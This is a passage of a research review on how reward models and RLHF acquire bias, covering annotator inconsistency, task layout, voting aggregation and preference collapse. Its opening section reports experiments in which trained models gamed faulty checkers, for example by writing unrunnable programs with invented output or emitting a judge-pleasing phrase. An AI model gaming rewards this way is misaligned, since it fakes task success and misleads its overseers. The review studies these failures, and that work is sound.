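| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
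| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the averaging view predicts, but OLMo still finished well behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers. The "python" error left both models far worse at arithmetic than they were before training.

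Training again reinforced answers with above-average rewards, this time in groups of four. If all four answers to a sum are wrong but one contains "python", that one gets the reward and becomes more likely. The models learned to write a short program, which they could not run, and make up its output, rather than just add the word to a normal answer. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then did the sum more or less properly. Accuracy stalled because wrong answers now got the same reward as right ones.

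Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase to predict which phrases harm training. It is the average amount by which answers containing the phrase would outscore other answers to the same question if the checker were accurate. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase that always earned the reward. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Accuracy fell to about 2%, as the model kept repeating its instructions. The phrase "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. That model reached 89% accuracy because it learned to do the sums before it learned to use the phrase. A faulty reward therefore matters most when the model already produces the behaviour being rewarded. The "python" error did not affect an instruction-tuned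 Qwen model that never wrote "python" during training.

Accuracy doesn't measure everything that changed. In one test, the checker rejected every answer in English, even if it was right. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which a developer would surely notice, and then improved at arithmetic, so the error seems only to have delayed its learning. OLMo instead got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This did more harm than accepting errors on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate, which would be a systematic bias.

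Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with checkers that nobody had sabotaged. In one study, a language model judge tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

A reward model trained on human labels could have the same effect as the checker if it had learned to overrate some feature, but human mistakes are rarely as regular as a rule that always accepts a keyword. When the "python" error occurred only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it at all. A correct answer always earned the reward, so doing the sum could earn more than an unreliable shortcut. However, a reward model can learn from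 occasional human mistakes to give a feature a small bonus every time. In *Learning Where It Matters*, flipping 10% of labels according to length cut accuracy far more than random flips did. That test is closer to the human case, although the researchers chose the pattern there too.

### People without settled opinions

To show that human labels contain such patterns, researchers need to look at how annotators contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues start with two older ideas from research on surveys and decisions.

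A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. They answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently between treatments when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of 10% mortality, though the two mean the same thing.

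If non-attitudes really are random, they should mostly average out in training. But constructed preferences depend on wording, order and other features of the item, many of which a model can detect.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 Americans, who all scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to how harmful a helpful answer would be. Ghafouri and colleagues counted an annotator as inconsistent if their ratings of two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

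These percentages depend heavily on which pairs count. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the share was 55%. Tightening the threshold to twice each annotator's usual variation lowered it to about 21%.

In the 44 clearest cases, a PRISM annotator rated exactly the same prompt and response from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, the same person gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. The person could easily have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive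 the other. Four cases looked like carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the user's words. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion about politics.

The researchers acknowledge that this classification is an interpretation. They decided whether a stable preference was plausible partly by the type of content, which helps explain why every greeting ended up among the non-attitudes. PRISM annotators also rated responses during full conversations, and the same greeting may have come across differently in a different conversation. Inattention is another possible explanation, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

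Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, offers more direct evidence that people hold these preferences loosely. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly displayed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The experiment suggests that a written justification is poor evidence of a considered preference. It doesn't show that any given share of labels is wrong, because labelling platforms don't swap people's choices.

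If people are least sure about close comparisons, their mistakes should cluster there. Wu tested how this affects a reward model by flipping 30% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, choosing either the closest pairs or the clearest ones. Flipping the closest pairs led an 86-million-parameter model to reverse 40% of its preferences, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random (44%). Flipping the clearest pairs reversed only 23%. Gao and colleagues had found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than uniform ones. The results probably differ because Wu flipped all the closest pairs, so the labels there were consistently wrong, while Gao and colleagues only made errors more frequent as pairs got closer. Unsure annotators would probably produce labels more like those of Gao and colleagues, with many mistakes but also many correct choices.

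### When wording shifts the average

Seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms provide a small test of whether human inconsistency leans in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent, differing only in wording. If the inconsistency were random, individuals would rate the two versions differently but the average ratings would match.

| Equivalent pair | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average for version A | Average for version B |
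|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

On the app prompts, more than a fifth of annotators contradicted themselves by over 30 points, and one gave ratings of 93 and 12. Yet the averages were only about a point apart, as the averaging view predicts. On the reactor prompts, a similar share of annotators contradicted themselves, including one who rated the first version 100 and the second 0, but the averages were 15 points apart.

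A model trained on the reactor ratings could learn that the wording of version A is more dangerous. Whether this would be a mistake depends on whether the prompts are equivalent. Version A mentions ignoring alarms, while version B mentions maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers see the same dangerous request in different technical language, but a single researcher made these judgments, and someone could reasonably find one version more alarming. They also surveyed 15 people on two pairs of equivalent prompts. The wording had a statistically significant effect for one pair but not the other.

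So wording sometimes shifts people's ratings in a common direction and sometimes only scatters them. Three pairs are far too few to tell which is more common.

### The 13-point gap between annotators

The broader claim that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction rests on a comparison between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If less consistent people are also more permissive, a dataset that counts everyone equally will give lower harm ratings than one that relies on consistent annotators.

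However, "inconsistent" does not have the same meaning here as in the earlier counts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the same annotator's ratings

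A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. But the ratio measures spread, and people can have good reasons to rate two prompts on the same theme differently. The prompts in Li and colleagues' dataset range from harmless to clearly harmful, and the annotators' ratings followed the intended level of harm fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. An annotator who distinguishes a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one gets a higher ratio than one who rates both at 90.

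The limits of the scale may also produce part of the correlation. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the person's own variance corrects for this in the simplest case, because that variance will also be small, but not when the ceiling affects some themes more than others.

In a hypothetical example, two annotators rate five prompts from a serious theme, with harm levels of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five mild prompts, with levels of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Both perceive these levels identically every time, but the strict annotator adds 30 points to each rating and the lenient one subtracts 30, within the scale's limits of 0 and 100. The strict annotator rates the serious prompts 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient one rates them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. For the serious theme, the inconsistency ratio is about 0.03 for the strict annotator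 and 0.33 for the lenient one. The strict annotator therefore looks about ten times as consistent, although neither gave contradictory ratings.

The effect is reversed for the mild prompts, so the result for a whole dataset depends on which themes dominate. The prompts that three models all place in a harm theme may well be the more serious ones. Random answering could also contribute. Someone who answers at random will average about 50, and will seem permissive if careful annotators rate most of the prompts higher. The appendices contain no check for any of this. An obvious check would be whether annotators who contradict themselves on equivalent prompts also give lower ratings, or whether the correlation holds among people who rarely use the ends of the scale.

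Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated this by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to combine both sets of changes, since 17 plus 11 is 28, or 18.7% of 150. If so, the figure for filtering out the less consistent half would be 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

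Some of those would probably change anyway. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a different group of five people can easily reach a different majority. The simulation did not include random halves of the annotator pool, which would have shown how many flips to expect by chance. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

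The researchers then tried to predict who would be inconsistent. Age, gender, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, and none was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Small effects are still possible, since the study covered only 97 annotators, but a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. Traits do slightly predict how harshly someone rates. In Li and colleagues' own analysis, traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits included, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

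The same analysis offers some support for the idea that inconsistency depends on the item. The inconsistency ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008). If people are more consistent on some subjects than others, a model could detect the subject and learn from the difference. But the prompts may be more varied in some themes than in others, which would raise every annotator's ratio in those themes.

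Ghafouri and colleagues show that people often contradict themselves and that wording sometimes shifts the average rating. But they did not train a model on either dataset, so their work can't show that a model would learn the shift. They call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

### How the layout of a task changes the model

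An older experiment did train models on the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using a set of 3,000 tweets, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. One layout showed both questions on a single screen. Two showed them on consecutive screens, with a different question first in each. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all of their tweets, up to 50, and then answered the other question for the same tweets. All five layouts used the same tweets and definitions.

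The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% with the single screen to 33.5% when annotators went through all their tweets for hate speech first. The share marking offensive language ranged from 51.6%, also with the single screen, to 59.0%. Annotators given a list may tick one box and move on. Seeing both options together may also lead them to treat hate speech and offensive language as alternatives. The experiment can't separate these explanations, or the effect of order from fatigue in the layouts with a second pass.

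The researchers then trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, on the labels from each layout, repeating the training ten times. They measured agreement between the models' predictions on new tweets using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. For offensive language, models from the four layouts with separate questions agreed closely, at 0.86 to 0.90, but their agreement with the single-screen models was 0.68 to 0.75. The single-screen labels had also differed from the rest, so the layout's effect on the labels very probably carried over into the models.

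For hate speech, agreement between models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no layout clearly stood out. Each layout had its own annotators, and the researchers did not train models on two separate groups using the same layout, so some of these differences may come from the annotators. The researchers also report how much the predictions differed, but not which models flagged more tweets. The result shows that how a team collects labels can change a model's predictions, but it doesn't measure whether they shift in a consistent direction.

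Unlike the problem in the long-answer example, layout affects every item in the dataset. Annotators who all use the same screen may agree with each other, so the inconsistency appears only when someone tries a second layout, which most teams have no reason to do. *Beyond Consensus* adds that the same text can be clear under one version of a task and ambiguous under another, and that finer rating scales produce more disagreement than yes-or-no labels.

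A more recent experiment comes closer to preference training. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. One stretch might collect more points while the other shows better decisions, and a reward-learning algorithm has to assume which standard people are using. Training annotators to use one standard brought their choices close to it. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question they asked. This also shifted people's choices and, in some settings, changed the reward function learned from those choices, although the effect was significant only for certain combinations of question and task.

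The researchers caution that the standards they compared largely coincide when people judge a single chatbot response, so the effect may be smaller there. There is little direct evidence of this. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), designing the interface for collecting preferences still depends more on judgment than on science.

Using language models as annotators doesn't avoid the problem. In 2023, Kern and colleagues did not know whether such models would be sensitive to layout. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), three OpenAI models compared descriptions of two businesses, and all three changed their ratings to some degree when the descriptions switched order. Many ratings also depended on whether the models judged the criteria separately or together.

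## The view that combining people who disagree favours one side

Annotators would still disagree about many responses even if they were well trained, took their time and made no mistakes. A reward model gives each response only one score, so training has to turn their conflicting votes into a single ranking. On this view, bias enters at that step, because the method of combining votes satisfies some annotators at the expense of others.

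Researchers have worked out exactly what standard training does with such votes, at least under idealized conditions. It is harder to say whether the result is unfair, because any method of combining conflicting votes disappoints someone.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, since most datasets pool labels anonymously. The standard an annotator had in mind and a momentary misjudgment can also be hidden context.

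In the main example, which is hypothetical, a company builds a chatbot to help American high school students apply to college, and asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

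Everyone in this example votes honestly. If the reward model were given a student's income, it could learn that the information helps some students and not others. Without the student's income, the model has to give one score for everyone.

### What the reward model learns

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

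Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ z) over the alternatives z

The proof uses the fact that each vote raises one response's score and lowers the other's, with larger changes when the model gave that result a lower probability. Training settles when these changes cancel out for every response. At that point, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. Since all responses are compared against the same alternatives, a response's average predicted win rate depends only on its own score and always rises with it. Ranking responses by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

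*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, which skips the reward model, still gives the largest increases in probability, relative to the reference policy, to the responses with the highest Borda counts.

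The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give every response its own score. Real reward models use the same weights for all responses, which can cause further distortions. Halpern and colleagues give mathematical examples in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the model ranks them the other way round.

Random label flips don't change the Borda ranking as long as the flip rate is below one half, because they pull every response's average win rate towards 50% by the same factor, as they do for a single pair. Correcting every flipped label would leave the same response on top, so any bias from combining people who disagree is a different problem from noise.

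Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every response. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others.

### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response B by 1 unit of benefit, and 20% prefer response A by 10 units. On average, A is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per person. But if everyone votes for the response they prefer, B wins 80% of the votes, and the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of B. More votes would only make this estimate more precise. In the Pell Grant example, too, a large majority gains a little and a small minority loses a lot.

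Self-inconsistency can help the minority here. Suppose each annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking their favourite. Those who prefer B by 1 unit choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer A by 10 units almost never choose B. B's share of the votes falls to about 58% and its lead in score to 0.34. If the majority preferred B by less than about half a unit, A would win. People with weak preferences contradict themselves more often, so the votes contain some information about strength of preference that perfectly consistent votes would not.

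In general, though, votes don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations for whom A is worth nothing. In one, half the people gain 3 units from B and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. If people vote for what they prefer, both populations split 50–50, so no algorithm can use the votes to tell them apart.

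A developer who wants to maximize average benefit therefore needs other information. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough if the developer knows which votes came from the same person. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### How a third response can change the winner

With only two responses, the Borda count always favours the majority's choice. With three or more, it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example, in which people again vote for the response that is worth more to them:

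| Response | Value to people | Average value | Head-to-head results | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | Beats Q and R with 60% each | 60% |
| Q | 3 for 90%, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | Loses to P with 40%, beats R with 90% | 65% |
| R | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | Loses to P with 40%, to Q with 10% | 25% |

P has the highest average value and wins both of its head-to-head votes, but the reward model gives Q the highest score because Q beats R by so much. Without R in the dataset, P would have scored highest.

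Recording only the majority vote for each pair also changes the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. P wins two, Q one and R none, so P ranks first. This seemingly routine data cleaning can therefore determine which response a chatbot learns to prefer.

The Borda count tends to favour responses that few people strongly dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average", even without training for caution. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have higher average value, but medium ones have the highest Borda count.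 However, if users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a medium summary wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons, so the effect is very small until a policy magnifies it.

Shirali and colleagues also analyzed a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four possible answers. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was no group's favourite, while averaging across groups ranked "not at all likely" highest. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner.

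A language model usually writes the alternatives that people compare. If it produces many paraphrases of one answer, each counts as a separate alternative to compare against, and the scores of other answers can change even though nobody has changed their opinion. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but a developer still has to decide which responses count as similar.

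### How training magnifies a narrow majority

In the necklace example, a weak penalty turned a 2-to-1 split into a near certainty. A weak penalty also amplifies much narrower majorities. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer response A and 45% prefer B. The score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the odds in favour of A become exp(0.20/0.1), or 7.4 to 1, so the policy chooses A about 88% of the time. With a new annotator pool that had the opposite split, the policy would choose A about 12% of the time.

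Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express this as a general rule for two responses. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × p^(1/β), where π₀ is its probability under the reference policy and p is the share of annotators who prefer it. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100.

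| Annotators who prefer A | Policy chooses A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In an earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They note that without any penalty, a 51–49 split would lead the policy to choose the majority's response every time.

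Their main concern, however, was the reference policy. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the trained policy multiplies the annotators' odds by the reference policy's odds. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer B, but the reference policy chooses A 90% of the time. The trained policy still chooses A 86% of the time, and a stronger penalty would keep it even closer to the reference policy. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 lowers A's share to about 14%, which exaggerates the majority's preference, since 40% of annotators prefer A.

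Both research groups propose rewarding the policy for varied outputs. Xiao and colleagues measured how far a policy's choices between pairs of responses differed from the reward model's preferences. Their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. A simpler version made OPT-1.3B produce nonsense because it also encouraged variety among meaningless text.

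Slocum and colleagues use separate settings for variety and for closeness to the reference policy. In principle, their method can make a policy's outputs match the split among annotators, apart from the influence of the reference policy. In practice, quality fell when they set variety too high, and a middle setting worked best. They suggest this is partly because some disagreement is noise. If 45% of votes go to B, choosing A more than 55% of the time is an improvement when the votes for B are mistakes, but it under-represents nearly half of the annotators when those votes are sincere, and the formula is the same in both cases.

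It may also be hard to tell which case applies. If the votes include the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, matching the votes exactly could still reproduce noise as if it were a minority view.

Real training may not go this far, especially if developers stop it early. But the predicted direction fits what researchers have observed. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% probability. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it often reused the same name and family relationship. Neither observation shows that β is the cause. The same step can also magnify leanings that most annotators share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows this for flattery and agreement with the user.

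### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on reward models built from Llama-2-7B. They used Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. The standard used for each pair is the hidden context, because a model trained on both sets doesn't receive it as input.

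They then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' choice of the more helpful response to an ordinary prompt.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
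|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. Harmful answers to these prompts are often more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and in a single score that helpfulness can outweigh the harm.

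The remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is:

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. Responses that people judge by conflicting standards should get a wide range of scores. The researchers could then score each response cautiously, using the 1st percentile of its distribution. For example, a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a cautious score of about −1.3, so it ranks below one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which has a cautious score of about −0.2.

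The reduction in harmful preferences came from cautious scoring. Without it, both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. The ten-level version with cautious scoring cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

The method also detected that the data was missing something. In the bell-curve version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

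To produce this conflict, however, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. In the original data, most harmful prompts came from the harmlessness set, so a reward model could predict the standard from the prompt. The researchers also tested only reward models, and didn't train a chatbot on the scores. Cautious scoring also favours one side, the annotators who object most strongly. That is sensible when they object that a response is dangerous, but less so when they simply dislike a political opinion.

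### One reward model or several

A different remedy is to learn several reward functions at once. Shen, Yao and colleagues (*MiCRo*, 2025) prove that if annotators belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. Suppose one group chooses A 90% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 10% of the time. A single model can correctly predict the overall 50–50 split, but its average loss per label is 0.69. A model given each annotator's group would have a loss of 0.33.

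Their system, also called MiCRo, is a mixture reward model. It combines the predictions of several reward functions, with weights that depend on the prompt:

P(A ≻ B | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B))

The reward functions learn from ordinary preference pairs without group labels. A second stage then uses 50 examples for each criterion, such as humor or factual accuracy, to learn which functions to rely on when a user states what they want.

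The researchers compared MiCRo with single reward models on RPR, a dataset in which each preference comes with a criterion. These are some of the nine accuracy scores:

| Criterion | Single model trained on RPR | Single model trained on a large general dataset | MiCRo trained on RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific rigor | 33.3% | 92.9% | 81.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3% | 91.6% | 85.6% |
| Humor | 88.1% | 94.1% | 91.1% |
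| User-friendliness | 79.8% | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Average of all nine | 65.9% | 80.0% | 82.2% |

The first column is probably the clearest example of a trained model favouring one side. A score of 33.3% on scientific rigour means the model usually chose the less rigorous response, though it did well for people who wanted humour. A single model trained on the general dataset did not have this problem with rigour but did worse on user-friendliness. The side a model favours seems to depend heavily on the mix of training data.

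These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers removed training pairs on which all criteria agreed, and MiCRo had information about what the user wanted that the single models had not learned to use. Its advantage was much smaller in other tests, at 78.3% against 76.3% on the HelpSteer2 dataset and 81.1% against 80.0% on RPR when both systems trained on the general data. Some of the user information was also synthetic, and in real conversations people often don't say which criterion they care about.

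### Some rule has to decide

Defenders of standard training can reply that any single policy has to resolve these conflicts somehow. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single voter always gets their way. The complaint that a rule sometimes gives an odd result therefore applies to every rule.

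Critics of the Borda count also disagree about what is wrong with it. In the Pell Grant example, the majority has too much influence, but *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects that the majority can have too little. In one example, three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, while the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, although most people prefer blue. Someone could equally defend red as a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last.

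The paper proposes maximal lotteries instead. The policy draws from a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. If one response beats every other head to head, it gets all the probability. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the lottery spreads probability among them. Halpern and colleagues report that, when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and have strong preferences, this rule's worst-case loss of average benefit is at most about half that of standard reward learning. But it doesn't protect minorities in a simple two-way split, where a response with 51% of the votes gets all the probability.

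Standard training may also follow the majority more often than the Borda theorem suggests. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that under plausible conditions such training chooses a response that wins every head-to-head vote. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their result assumes that one annotator labels each pair. The majority on that pair is then one person's vote, which may not match what most people want.

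Shirali and colleagues argue for maximizing average benefit across types of user. This would count the full value of the Pell Grant information, but it requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. It also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Whether the outcome is a bias therefore depends on the developer's goal. In the 80–20 example, a score gap of 1.39 is an accurate estimate if the goal is to follow the majority. If the goal is to maximize average benefit, the gap has the wrong sign and more labels won't correct it, so it is biased in the statistical sense.

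Majority rule is easiest to defend when everyone needs the same answer, the annotators resemble the users and the losing side gives up little, as with a default format for lists. A shared standard can also be reasonable when safety or factual accuracy matters more than individual taste. None of this applies to the Pell Grant chatbot, whose high-income customers outvote the students with the most to lose. The chatbot could ask students about their income instead of choosing between the two groups.

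Whatever the developer's goal, it is hard to defend ranking P below Q because the dataset happened to contain R, or changing an answer's score because a language model paraphrased a competing answer many times. Turning a 55% majority into 88% of outputs is a problem for a developer who wants the model to reflect a range of opinions, but not for one who wants the most popular answer every time. Developers use β mainly to stop a policy from drifting into odd text, so they may set how often the model gives the minority's preferred answer without considering it.

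## The view that the bias comes from what annotators share or from the starting model

People who hold the fourth view look at what the labels have in common, whereas the earlier views start from differences between labels. If most annotators slightly prefer long, neatly formatted or agreeable answers, the model will learn that preference, however much they disagree about everything else. Other biases may come from the text the model was trained on before it received any feedback.

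Experiments support both parts of this view, but for different biases. For example, a preference for long answers can come from annotators, while a preference for the word "freedom" over "love" seems to come from the starting model.

### Splitting a leaning into two parts

Ferrara and colleagues describe an annotator's bias with a single number. Suppose some responses carry a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a woman's name in the signature. Annotator k then judges each response as if its score were:

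perceived score = r(x, y) + θₖ δ(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the score the response deserves, δ(x, y) is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is how strongly annotator k leans toward the feature. If two responses differ only in the feature, an annotator with θₖ = 1 picks the one that has it 73% of the time.

Each leaning has a shared part and a personal part:

θₖ = θ̄ + εₖ

The shared part, θ̄, is the average leaning of all annotators, and εₖ is annotator k's deviation from that average. If three annotators have leanings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the shared part is 1.0 and the deviations are −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

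A policy can express the shared part by making every response with the feature more likely. It can't express the deviations, because its only input is the prompt, which doesn't identify the annotator. To match all three people, it would have to give the same response a lower score for the first annotator and a higher one for the third. If some function of the prompt and response equalled εₖ for every annotator, the deviations would all be equal, and since they add up to zero, each would be zero.

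### Why votes cannot separate bias from quality

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone don't contain enough information for a team to estimate θ̄ and subtract it.

Their example is a response signed "Emily Miller" and an identical one signed "Greg Miller". Let a be the extra score that the policy gives the Emily version, beyond any preference in the reference policy. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that annotator k picks Emily are then a + θₖ. With enough votes a team can learn this sum for every annotator, but not how it divides into a and θₖ. For the three annotators above, two opposite explanations fit equally well:

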